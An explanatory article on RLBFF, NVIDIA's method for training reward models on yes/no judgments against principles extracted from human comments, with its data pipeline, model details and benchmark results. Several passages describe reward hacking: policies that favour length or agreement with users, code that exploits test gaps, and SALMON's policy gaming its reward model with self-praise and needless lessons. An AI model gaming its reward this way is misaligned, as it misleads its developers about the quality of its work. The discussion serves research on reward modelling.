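# RLBFF: training reward models on yes/no judgments against stated principles

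## What is binary flexible feedback, and how does it relate to human preferences and verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF) is a method for training reward models, which score a language model's responses. It turns people's written comments on a response into yes/no judgments, each about one short principle such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". A reward model trained on these judgments can score a response against whatever principle the user names. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA proposed the method in *RLBFF* on 25 September 2025 and presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They describe it as a bridge between human preferences and automatic checks of correctness, two established ways of rewarding language models.

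### Rewards from people and rewards from checkers

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model, here called the policy, writes responses to prompts. Each response receives a numerical score, the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a reward model. Paying people to score every response would cost far too much, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments and train a reward model to predict them. Usually an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To learn from such pairs, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write it as

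$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r$ the reward model's score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a person prefers the first. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, which widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. The policy is then trained to maximise its average score minus a penalty that grows as it drifts from its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy can lose other things people want, such as grammatical text.

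Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checking function. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, otherwise keeps the RLHF objective. For a maths problem, the function compares the final answer with a reference answer. For an instruction with a countable requirement, such as using a word a set number of times, it checks the count. A response gets the full reward if it passes and none if it fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds unit tests for code, proof checkers for logic, database lookups for facts and the final result for games.

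Both kinds of reward can work with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that the NVIDIA team also uses. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Responses with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward.

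### Adding a principle to the label

Wang and colleagues build their format from two existing ones, taking the all-or-nothing reward from RLVR. They also note a parallel with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), whose loss function draws on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO trains the policy directly on responses labeled desirable or undesirable, with no pairs and no separate reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat DPO, a standard method for learning from pairs, on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even when they made the labels by splitting up the pairs DPO had used. So a good/bad label can carry enough information to train on, at least at those sizes.

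A KTO label, however, doesn't record why a response was judged desirable or undesirable. An undesirable response may be wrong, rude, rambling, or some mixture of these. An RLVR label always reflects whether the answer was correct. RLBFF keeps the binary label and adds the reason to the input as a principle. Given a prompt, a response and a principle, the label is yes if the response satisfies the principle and no if it does not. This is close to an RLVR label if the principle is always "correctness", and it becomes a KTO label if the principle is removed.

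In one of the paper's examples, a person's feedback on a coding answer praises it for fixing the problem and following the user's requirements, but adds that some comments inside the code would have helped. RLBFF turns this feedback into a yes for "follows the user's requirements" and a no for "includes inline comments". A single overall grade would not have recorded the criticism separately from the praise.

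Wang and colleagues use principles because people like responses for different reasons in different places. On some Reddit forums the most upvoted comment is the funniest, while on Stack Exchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. A model trained on both sets of votes without the reasons behind them has an unclear target.

RLBFF labels single responses because people normally comment on one thing at a time. A restaurant review, for example, describes one restaurant and seldom compares it with another by name. Comparing pairs also introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. The restaurant analogy is inexact because HelpSteer3, the dataset RLBFF uses, has two responses to every prompt. But its annotators commented on each response separately, which is the feedback RLBFF needs.

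The labels are binary because five-point scales are hard to calibrate between people, so one annotator's 3 can be another's 4. Wang and colleagues expect this to get worse at the level of a single principle, where annotators would have to agree on the line between "concise" and "very concise". It is easier to judge only whether a response is concise. The drawback is that a response that barely passes gets the same label as one that passes easily.

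Binary flexible feedback allows only yes or no, so it cannot mark a principle as irrelevant. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar problem. The researchers asked Llama 3 70B whether responses followed particular safety rules, but some rules had no bearing on the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection when the question was about cybercrime. They scored each response by the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", and found that both probabilities fell when the rule was irrelevant. This drop was a useful sign of irrelevance, and it was possible because the model could also put probability on other words. RLBFF trains its reward models to answer only "Yes" or "No", so a user who names an irrelevant principle still gets a verdict.

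### The four-way comparison

Wang and colleagues rate the three kinds of feedback as good or poor on four counts.

| | Wide coverage | Interpretability | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | good | poor | poor | good |
| Verifiable rewards (RLVR) | poor | good | good | poor |
| Binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) | good | good | good | good |

Binary flexible feedback covers as wide a range of requests as human preferences do, because a principle can name anything that people value in a response. People can compare two responses to almost any request, whereas verifiable rewards require a task whose result a program can test. A trained model may still handle a principle poorly if it is unlike those in its training data.

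Bradley-Terry scores are hard to interpret because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss, so a score of -14.5 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The score also comes without a reason. A yes/no judgment against a named principle solves the first problem because each label can be interpreted on its own. It partly solves the second because the user knows which quality the model was scoring, but a model that answers in one step still doesn't explain its answer.

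Precision here means that only responses that deserve high rewards receive them. Wang and colleagues equate low precision with reward hacking, in which a response earns reward through features that do not make it better, such as length or agreement with the user's beliefs. They argue that a reward model tied to one specific principle is less likely to reward such features than one trained on overall preference.

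Verifiers fall short on recall, meaning that they fail to reward some responses that deserve it. If the reference answer is "3 hours" and the response says "180 minutes", a checker that matches text may reject a correct answer, and the same can happen with 90° and 0.5π in geometry. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite for this, describes rule-based verifiers in mathematics as having high precision but frequent false negatives. RLBFF trains its reward models on top of large language models, which have already learned that 180 minutes equals 3 hours.

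### How far the bridge reaches

RLBFF uses binary labels, as RLVR does, but without the verification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the absence of reward model error as the key advantage of RLVR over RLHF. An RLVR checker applies a fixed rule, and the remaining danger is an answer that passes the check without being right, such as code that exploits gaps in its tests. RLBFF instead uses a trained neural network to judge whether a response is, for example, "clear". Like any other reward model, this network can be wrong or learn to reward the wrong features. In this respect, RLBFF is a form of RLHF with better-labelled data.

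In the "180 minutes" example, an RLVR checker has a reference answer, and the hard part is recognizing that the two expressions are equivalent. The RLBFF reward model receives the conversation and the principle, but no reference answer. To judge "correctness of answer", it must know or work out that the journey takes 3 hours before it can use its knowledge of units. It may well accept a right answer in an unusual form, but it may also accept a plausible wrong answer that a comparison with the reference would catch.

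Having a language model compare answers with the reference can also improve recall. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this on answers that rule-based checkers had marked wrong, and found that model-based verifiers that reason step by step could handle the complex cases. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. RLVR in practice therefore already includes some learned judges, so the gap that RLBFF aims to bridge is narrower than the table implies. However, these verifiers cannot judge clarity or tone, because there is no reference answer for either.

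Some outside evidence supports the NVIDIA team's argument about precision. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, observed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow yes/no questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate a response against a whole policy. But accuracy on the narrow questions varied widely between graders. On 518 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, it averaged about 44% for the smallest grader and about 94% for the largest. A named principle therefore helps if the judge is good enough, which a yes/no format doesn't guarantee.

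A reward based on a stated principle also does not measure qualities outside that principle. For example, a reward for clarity alone would not penalize a response that is clear but false. The training results are the place to check whether policies trained with RLBFF exploit such gaps. Wang and colleagues argue for their ratings in terms of precision and recall but measure neither. Measuring them would require a set of responses with human yes/no labels and a count of how many bad responses the model accepted and how many good ones it rejected. Their benchmarks instead record how often a model prefers the better of two responses, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

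Other researchers have addressed the gap between human preferences and verifiable rewards in different ways. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends RLVR to medicine and science with rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each prompt. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) aims to extend RLVR beyond pattern-matching checks to noisier real-world subjects. RLBFF differs from the rubric approach by judging responses against one principle at a time and by taking its principles from what people wrote about actual responses.

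### Forerunners, and the claim to be first

Giving a reward model a written criterion predates RLBFF. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) presented Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind. Its developers wrote 23 rules for good dialogue conduct and asked people to rate conversations against each rule separately. They then trained a reward model that reads a dialogue together with a rule and answers Yes or No, and they used its probability as a reward. This is nearly the RLBFF format, and the labels also came from people. The rule-conditioned model did better than a general classifier, which is early support for naming the criterion.

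A year later Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, built what they called an instructable reward model. It takes the prompt, the response and a list of principles written by people, and returns one score. A language model produced synthetic preferences by comparing two responses under each principle, and the reward model learned from those preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers turned some principles into their opposites during training so that the reward model would have to use the text of a principle to score responses correctly.

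SALMON is also relevant to the precision argument. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues saw their policy hack the principle-following reward model in three ways: it gave high-level advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers, and added needless lessons. They wrote a new principle against each behavior and reported that these worked very well. Stated principles did not prevent reward hacking, but they let the researchers correct it, once spotted, without collecting new preference data.

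OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, described by Mu and colleagues, uses a prompted language model instead of training a reward model to follow rules. The language model estimates the probability that each of a set of statements is true of a response, such as "it contains judgmental language". The method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. It scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Its rules cover only safety behaviour, and Wang and colleagues contrast this small, fixed set with their own 1,000 or more principles.

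*RewardAnything* (2025), by Yu, Zeng and colleagues, is the recent work most similar to RLBFF. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, logic, tone and style, and had four large language models score responses from 1 to 5 on each. Their reward model writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks a group of responses. RLBFF instead draws its principles from human comments and uses yes-or-no judgments rather than five-point scores.

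Wang and colleagues acknowledge RewardAnything, but call the faster of their own two models "the first Scalar RM to enable grounding by user-specified principles". A scalar reward model gives its score in one step, whereas RewardAnything may write thousands of tokens first. SALMON contradicts the claim. In it, Sun and colleagues describe a reward model that follows arbitrary principles written by people and scores by a linear projection from the last token to a single number, with no written reasoning. They also changed the principles after training the reward model, which is what "user-specified" requires. Sparrow is a partial precedent because its reward model takes the rule as text and scores in one step, but its developers worked from a fixed list of rules. The RLBFF paper cites neither SALMON nor Sparrow.

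RLBFF is still new in a narrower sense than these earlier methods might suggest. It has more than a thousand principles, and both the principles and the yes/no answers are derived from comments that people wrote. Sparrow had human labels for 23 rules, while SALMON had open-ended principles with labels from a language model. Yu and colleagues also note that SALMON's team released neither the weights of the instructable reward model nor its synthetic training data, and did not systematically test how well the model handled new principles.

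## How is written feedback turned into a reward model that follows a chosen principle?

RLBFF takes its comments from HelpSteer3, the third generation of NVIDIA's open datasets of human judgments on AI responses. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), has about 37,000 samples rated for overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept those five ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added 7,118 preference pairs, for which annotators chose the better response, marked how much better it was and briefly justified the choice. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 7,000 annotators were recruited from over 80 countries and asked to write comments on each response instead. The dataset has 40,821 samples, each with one prompt, two responses and up to three comments per response. *HelpSteer3-Preference*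 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences on the same prompts and responses, so researchers can compare the two kinds of feedback.

### Why use comments at all?

A preference label records which response won and perhaps by how much, so it loses details such as the missing inline comments in the coding example. Ratings on fixed attributes recover only some of this detail. In *HelpSteer2*, the correctness rating has a correlation of 0.943 with the overall helpfulness rating, so it adds little information. Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer3 paper that a low correctness score on a response of several thousand words doesn't show where the mistake is, and that annotators who agree on how helpful a response is may still notice different things to improve.

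HelpSteer2-Preference trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write out an annotator's justification before naming the better of two responses. This model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better response, while the same model trained to output only the winner scored 90.0. Learning to imitate people's explanations therefore made the model slightly worse at judging responses. RLBFF avoids this imitation by using annotators' comments only as a source of yes/no labels.

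### Extracting the principles

HelpSteer3 annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each response and were not allowed to use language models. They had to begin with "The response is ... helpful" and fill the gap with a word from "not" to "perfectly". Three to five people worked on each task, and the team kept the three comments whose overall verdicts agreed most.

Wang and colleagues use DeepSeek V3-0324 to find the principles in a comment. They considered it the strongest open-weight model without built-in reasoning at the time. They prompt it to list the principles that the comment applies to the response. For each principle, the model must first copy the relevant words from the comment and then answer "yes", "no" or "partially" to whether the response satisfies it. This step produced the yes and the no in the coding example.

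The prompt contains the annotator's comment but not the user's question or the response, so DeepSeek has little room to replace the annotator's judgment of the response with its own. It also cannot detect the annotator's mistakes. If an annotator praises the accuracy of a false answer, the extracted label is "accuracy: yes".

Wang and colleagues give no example extractions in the prompt, because examples heavily skewed the extracted principles in early trials. They ask for a quotation from the comment to support each principle because the model often invented principles otherwise. A string-matching program, RapidFuzz, then finds the part of the comment most similar to each quotation and scores the match out of 100. They discard principles whose quotations score 60 or below, which removed 2.2% of them. The threshold is loose enough to allow a light paraphrase, and the test can't detect a principle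 or an answer that misreads a genuine quotation.

Two further filters remove labels that would be poor training material:

- "Helpfulness" made up 4.5% of the raw principles, since every comment opens by rating it. It is an overall grade rather than one specific quality, so the team dropped it.
- "Partially" was the answer for 13.8%. The team dropped these too, because the word could mean 10% or 90% and annotators differ in how they use it.

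Of the remaining labels, 64.6% are yes and 35.4% are no. Removing the partial cases makes the labels cleaner, but the reward models then never train on a response that people described as partly satisfying a principle.

### Keeping what all the annotators mention

The last filter is by far the most severe. One person's comment may reflect a personal taste, so Wang and colleagues keep a principle only if every other annotator of the same response raised a similar one. With numerical ratings, checking agreement is simple arithmetic. Here one annotator may have written about "correctness" and another about "accuracy of information", so the team uses an embedding model, Qwen-3-8B Embedding, which converts each phrase into a long list of numbers (a vector). Phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

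$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Wang and colleagues keep a principle if each of the other annotators has at least one principle whose similarity to it is above 0.8. They chose this threshold by inspecting examples at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and later tested the alternatives on benchmarks.

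Suppose one annotator's feedback yields "includes inline comments", a second's yields "presence of code comments", and a third's yields only "accuracy" and "clarity". The first two phrases might well be similar enough to match, but RLBFF still drops both because the third annotator didn't mention code comments.

The pipeline started with about 1.2 million principles and kept about 100,000, or one in twelve. Merging near-duplicates from three annotators leaves about 33,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues report an average of 1.27 surviving principles per comment. That average must cover only the comments that kept at least one principle, because HelpSteer3 has at most about 245,000 comments, and 1.27 principles for each would total over 300,000. On that reading, roughly two thirds of the comments contributed nothing to the final data.

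Wang and colleagues accept this loss deliberately, because they had more principles than they needed and preferred discarding good ones to training on bad ones. But the filter works against the main reason for using comments, which is that they can record details a preference label leaves out. If only one careful reader notices a bug in an edge case, the consensus rule removes that observation. The remaining principles tend to be qualities that come up in almost any review. The most common words among them are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance", and 55% of the principles are a single word.

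The 33,000 examples contain 1,414 distinct principles, counted by wording. Several wordings can name nearly the same quality, so the number of separate qualities is smaller. The range of principles also depends on what NVIDIA asked annotators to look for. Its instructions for coding tasks encouraged them to mention whether the code had enough comments, which may be why inline comments come up in the paper's example. The HelpSteer3 team also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so the data should contain little about handling harmful requests.

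As the paper describes it, the consensus rule compares the annotators' principles but not their answers. Three annotators could all write about clarity while one of them finds the response unclear. Such conflicts are less likely because the HelpSteer3 team had already selected comments with similar overall verdicts, but two people can both call a response "mostly helpful" and disagree about its clarity. The paper doesn't explain how the merging step handles such disagreements.

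### Do the labels match the comments?

Three volunteers checked a random sample of 126 extractions, each taking less than an hour. For each item, they read a comment and one principle extracted from it, then judged whether the principle and its yes/no answer were both faithful to the comment. The majority judged the extraction faithful in 112 of the 126 cases (88.9%).

The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 93%. If the measured rate is right, about one label in nine doesn't match the comment it came from. That is a fair amount of noise for a method whose main appeal is precise labels, although a model can still learn from noisy data if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

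The volunteers' agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.447, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. A moderate kappa can still mean that raters agreed on most items, because when most items deserve the same answer, raters often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. If the volunteers approved 85% of the items overall, for instance, chance alone would make two of them agree 74.5% of the time, and a kappa of 0.447 would mean that they actually agreed about 86% of the time.

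The volunteers checked DeepSeek's labels against the annotators' comments, which doesn't test whether the annotators judged the responses correctly. For accurate judgments, the method relies on recruiting qualified annotators (people with relevant degrees for science questions and software experience for code) and on the agreement filters.

### The scalar model and its score

Once the labels exist, Wang and colleagues no longer use the comments. They train two reward models, which they call the Flexible Principles models, on the labelled responses.

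The scalar reward model starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Its input is the conversation followed by a question about whether the response satisfies the named principle, ending with "Only answer Yes or No." Training raises the probability of the correct word. The model trains on the data once, as the Bradley-Terry baseline does, because Bradley-Terry models are known to overfit after a single pass.

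To score a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ on a principle $c$, the user doesn't need the word that the model would print. The reward is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$r(x, y, c) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x, y, c)$$

After training, nearly all the probability falls on these two words. If $p$ is the probability of "Yes", the probability of "No" is then about $1 - p$, and the reward becomes the log-odds of a yes:

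$$r = \log \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}}$$

The model card for the released model (NVIDIA, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt is "What is 1+1?" and the principle is "correctness". The response "1+1=2" scores 4.875 and "1+1=3" scores -4.875. Since $e^{4.875}$ is about 131, the first score means odds of about 131 to 1 that the response is correct, or a probability of about 0.992. For the second response, the odds are reversed and the probability is about 0.008.

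The code on the card computes the score without calculating any probabilities. A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score $z$, called a logit, and the log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens. That term cancels in the subtraction:

$$\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

The model therefore needs only one pass through the network, so Wang and colleagues class it as scalar even though it technically generates a token.

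Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed zero point, at which the model assigns yes and no equal probability. A score of -14.5 therefore means the model assigns no a much higher probability than yes.

Wang and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of confidence that the response fulfils the principle, but according to NVIDIA's model card, a higher score means that the response fulfils it "to a larger extent". A response that clearly meets a conciseness principle should get a confident yes whether it is just concise enough or extremely concise. Because the training data has only yes and no labels, it doesn't directly teach the model to distinguish these two cases. In practice, confidence and degree probably rise together, since annotators are more likely to agree on clear cases, but Wang and colleagues don't test this. They also don't test calibration, meaning whether responses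 with a score of 4.875 satisfy the principle about 99% of the time. In the model card, NVIDIA claims only that scores rank responses to the same prompt, so the probabilities are best treated as a convenient way to read the scale.

### The generative model

The generative reward model starts from Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba that reasons in writing before it answers. Its prompt contains the conversation, the principle, and instructions to think step by step, cite concrete evidence from the conversation, and finish with "Final Judgment: Yes" or "Final Judgment: No". The score is again the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", taken where the verdict appears. Because the score depends on the preceding reasoning, a second run with different reasoning can produce a different score for the same response.

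Wang and colleagues have no example reasoning for this model to copy, so they train it with GRPO. The model writes eight judgments for each example, and training makes those that lead to a better verdict more likely. The reward is again the log-probability difference. For an example labelled no, the sign of the difference must be reversed, or training would push the model towards the wrong verdict; the paper leaves this step implicit. Only the verdict is rewarded, so training does not check whether the written reasoning is sound or is the real basis for the judgment.

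Anyone reimplementing the method has to handle missing log-probabilities, which the paper and the published code treat differently. vLLM, the software that runs the model, returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 likeliest tokens, so "No" may be missing when "Yes" has a very high probability. According to the paper, the reward is then set to -50, which the team says improves calibration by penalizing very low probabilities for either word. The code NVIDIA (2025) published with the generative model instead sets a minimum of -50 for each word's log-probability. A very confident yes therefore scores up to +50 under the code, but -50 under a literal reading of the paper.

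### Cost and release

| | Scalar model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B |
| Output | one token | reasoning, then a verdict |
| Training method | predict the label | GRPO |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Training compute | 24 node-hours | 512 node-hours |
| Time per task | under 0.1 seconds | over 10 seconds |
| 80 GB GPUs needed to run it | at least 2 | at least 1 |

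A node here is a machine with eight H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips, so the two training runs took 192 and 4,096 chip-hours. The scalar model took slightly less compute than the Bradley-Terry baseline, which used 30 node-hours. The generative model is less than half the size of the scalar one but took 21 times as much compute to train, mostly because it has to write out its reasoning repeatedly. Because of this, Wang and colleagues compared different versions of the data using only scalar models, then trained a single generative model on the version that had worked best.

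The difference in running time matters more to most users. Training a policy can require scoring hundreds of thousands of responses, and a reward model that takes ten seconds for each needs many copies running in parallel. Ten seconds per answer may be acceptable for ranking a few candidate answers to a hard question. Both models accept up to 128,000 tokens, but the scalar model was trained only on conversations of up to about 4,000 tokens and the generative model on up to about 8,000, so their scores for longer conversations are extrapolations.

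NVIDIA released both reward models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 October 2025, a month after the paper. The scalar model is called Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle and the generative one Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle. On the same day NVIDIA (2025) released Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-RLBFF, the policy trained with the method. All three are under the NVIDIA Open Model License, and the scalar model is also subject to Meta's licence terms for Llama 3.3. NVIDIA's Hugging Face page still listed all three in July 2026.

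The model cards list HelpSteer3 as the training data and its labelling method as "Human". That is accurate for the comments, but DeepSeek extracted the yes/no labels from them. HelpSteer3 is public under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. The paper includes the extraction prompt and filter thresholds, so other researchers can run the same procedure on the comments or on their own written feedback.

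## What do the reward-model benchmarks show?

Reward-model benchmarks measure how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score, so random guessing would score about 50%. Wang and colleagues tested both Flexible Principles models on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on their own PrincipleBench. The scalar model beat a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses on all three, but much of its lead on JudgeBench depends on which principle the researchers named at test time.

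### What the benchmarks contain

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 529 in maths, 441 on safety, 228 in code and 129 in ordinary chat. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, both written in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. The better answer has the more elaborate style on easy items and the plainer style on hard ones, so a reward model that favours length and formatting will pick the worse answer on hard items.

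The overall score is the average of the four domain scores, which gives each chat prompt about four times the weight of a maths prompt. The averaging method affects the ranking. Yu and colleagues reported 86.4 for RewardAnything, which would put it just above the best RLBFF model. Wang and colleagues worked out that this was an average over prompts and recalculated it as an average over domains, which gave 83.1.

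JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, covering general knowledge, logical reasoning, maths and coding. Each pair is worth 0.29 points, and a score near 80 has a margin of error of about four points.

*RewardBench*, the older standard, is a collection of response pairs in chat, reasoning and safety. NVIDIA calls RM-Bench "an improved variant of RewardBench", and it is harder. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an NVIDIA model that led RewardBench in October 2024 with 94.1, scores 70.7 on RM-Bench and 43.1 on its hard items, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues report no RewardBench score for either of their models, and as of December 2026 nobody else appears to have published one on RewardBench or its successor, *RewardBench 2*.

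RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, so the RLBFF team made PrincipleBench to cover other qualities. The annotators behind HelpSteer3-Preference had marked specific faults in responses, such as repetition, missing information or the wrong language, but NVIDIA hadn't released those marks. The team obtained the marks for the validation prompts, which are separate from the training data, and reworded each fault as a principle, such as "avoidance of repetition". They kept an item only if all three annotators agreed and exactly one of the two responses satisfied the principle. This left 487 pairs, some with up to ten earlier turns of conversation.

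### The main results

| | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Flexible Principles, scalar | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Flexible Principles, generative | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The scalar model gets 26 more pairs right than the Bradley-Terry model on JudgeBench, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. On PrincipleBench it gets ten more right out of 487, which could be due to chance.

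On RM-Bench, the scalar model's gain comes from the hard items, where style favors the wrong answer. It scores 80.5 on these, compared with 64.2 for the Bradley-Terry model. On the easy items, where style favors the right answer, it scores slightly lower, 85.5 compared with 89.2. One would expect this pattern from a model that relies less on style. These results are the best evidence for the claim that naming a principle reduces reward hacking, although they cover only length and formatting.

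More than half of the overall 5.1-point gain comes from chat, where the score rises from 73.6 to 85.3. The maths score falls slightly, from 82.7 to 81.9. If every prompt counted equally, the overall gain would be about 3.4 points.

Other Bradley-Terry models come closer on RM-Bench. The scalar model's card lists NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual at 82.4, 1.2 points behind the scalar model. The RLBFF paper's results table doesn't include the multilingual model. That model scores 69.4 on JudgeBench, so the scalar model still has a large lead there.

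The advantage also shrinks with a smaller starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the RLBFF scalar model scores 72.5 on RM-Bench and 64.0 on JudgeBench, against 71.4 and 62.9 for Bradley-Terry. The score on hard items still rises from 56.6 to 63.7, but a lower score on easy items cancels part of the gain. Judging a response against a named principle may require abilities that an 8-billion-parameter model only partly has. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar reward models improve only marginally between about 8 and 70 billion parameters. The RLBFF scalar model gains 11 points on RM-Bench over that range, so it may be an exception, though the two studies used different benchmarks.

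### How much depends on the chosen principle?

Since the Flexible Principles models need a principle to judge against, Wang and colleagues chose one for each benchmark category:

- On RM-Bench, they used "correctness of answer" for maths, "accuracy of facts" for chat and "accuracy" for code. Safety had two principles: "safety compliance" for requests the model should refuse, and "compliance with prompt instructions" for requests it should answer.
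- On JudgeBench, they used "accuracy" for knowledge, "correctness of answer" for maths, "instruction compliance" for coding and "ethical compliance" for reasoning.

The safety principles reveal part of the answer. The hard part of a safety item is deciding whether to refuse, and the choice of principle already indicates which kind of request the item contains, information that a Bradley-Terry model doesn't receive.

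"Ethical compliance" is a strange principle for judging answers to logical reasoning problems, and the team doesn't explain why they chose it. If they tried several principles on the benchmark and kept the best, the reported score is too optimistic, because someone with a new task has no answer key to help them pick a principle.

Two further experiments help separate the sources of the gain. In one, the team trained a scalar model on yes/no labels for a single principle, "helpfulness". In the other, they tested the finished Flexible Principles model with "accuracy of information" as the principle for every item.

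| Scalar model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard items | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested on one | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested on one per category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

With a fixed principle, the model keeps 3.4 points of its 5.1-point lead over the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench, and nearly all of its improvement on hard items. The helpfulness model achieves about half of that hard-item improvement, so yes/no labels seem to help even without varied principles. Two thirds of the drop from fixing the principle is in safety, where the model's score falls from 96.9 to 92.2, close to the Bradley-Terry model's 91.4.

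On JudgeBench, however, using a fixed principle reduces the lead over Bradley-Terry from 7.4 points to 2.0, a lead of only seven pairs. The model is also sensitive to small changes in how a principle is worded. In the knowledge category, replacing "accuracy" with "accuracy of information" lowers the score from 74.0 to 70.1, although most people would treat the two phrases as equivalent. Anyone using the model for a new task should test several wordings on examples with known answers.

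Wang and colleagues conclude that training on many principles can benefit even users who want only one. The RM-Bench scores support this (81.9 against 79.9), but the two models score about the same on JudgeBench.

### Changing the training data

The team also varied the data for the scalar model. They changed the similarity threshold, which sets how closely annotators' principles must match to pass the consensus filter. In a separate test, they used equal numbers of yes and no labels for each principle.

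| Training data | Examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| Threshold 0.8 (default) | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |
| Threshold 0.8, balanced labels | 16,000 | 81.5 | 76.3 |

All four versions, even the one trained on 11,000 examples, beat the Bradley-Terry model on both public benchmarks, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of threshold. The evidence for a threshold of 0.8 in particular is weaker. Wang and colleagues report one score per setting, and the JudgeBench differences amount to 9 and 14 pairs, so another training run might change the order.

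Balancing the yes and no labels required discarding about half of the data, which makes the drop on RM-Bench hard to interpret. The 0.9 threshold also reduced the data and led to a similar drop, so the smaller dataset may be the cause. Either way, the surplus of yes labels doesn't seem to do much harm.

### The generative model's lead on JudgeBench

When Wang and colleagues checked the JudgeBench leaderboard on 24 September 2025, the best score was 80.9. Their generative model scored 81.4, which put it first, but the difference is only about two pairs out of 350, effectively a tie.

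Its lead over other generative reward models is much larger, but part of that lead comes from the scoring rule. Many of those models read both responses together and choose between them. To control for position bias, JudgeBench counts such a model as correct only if it picks the better response in both orders, so a model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. The Flexible Principles models score each response separately, so order can't affect them, and guessing would score 50%.

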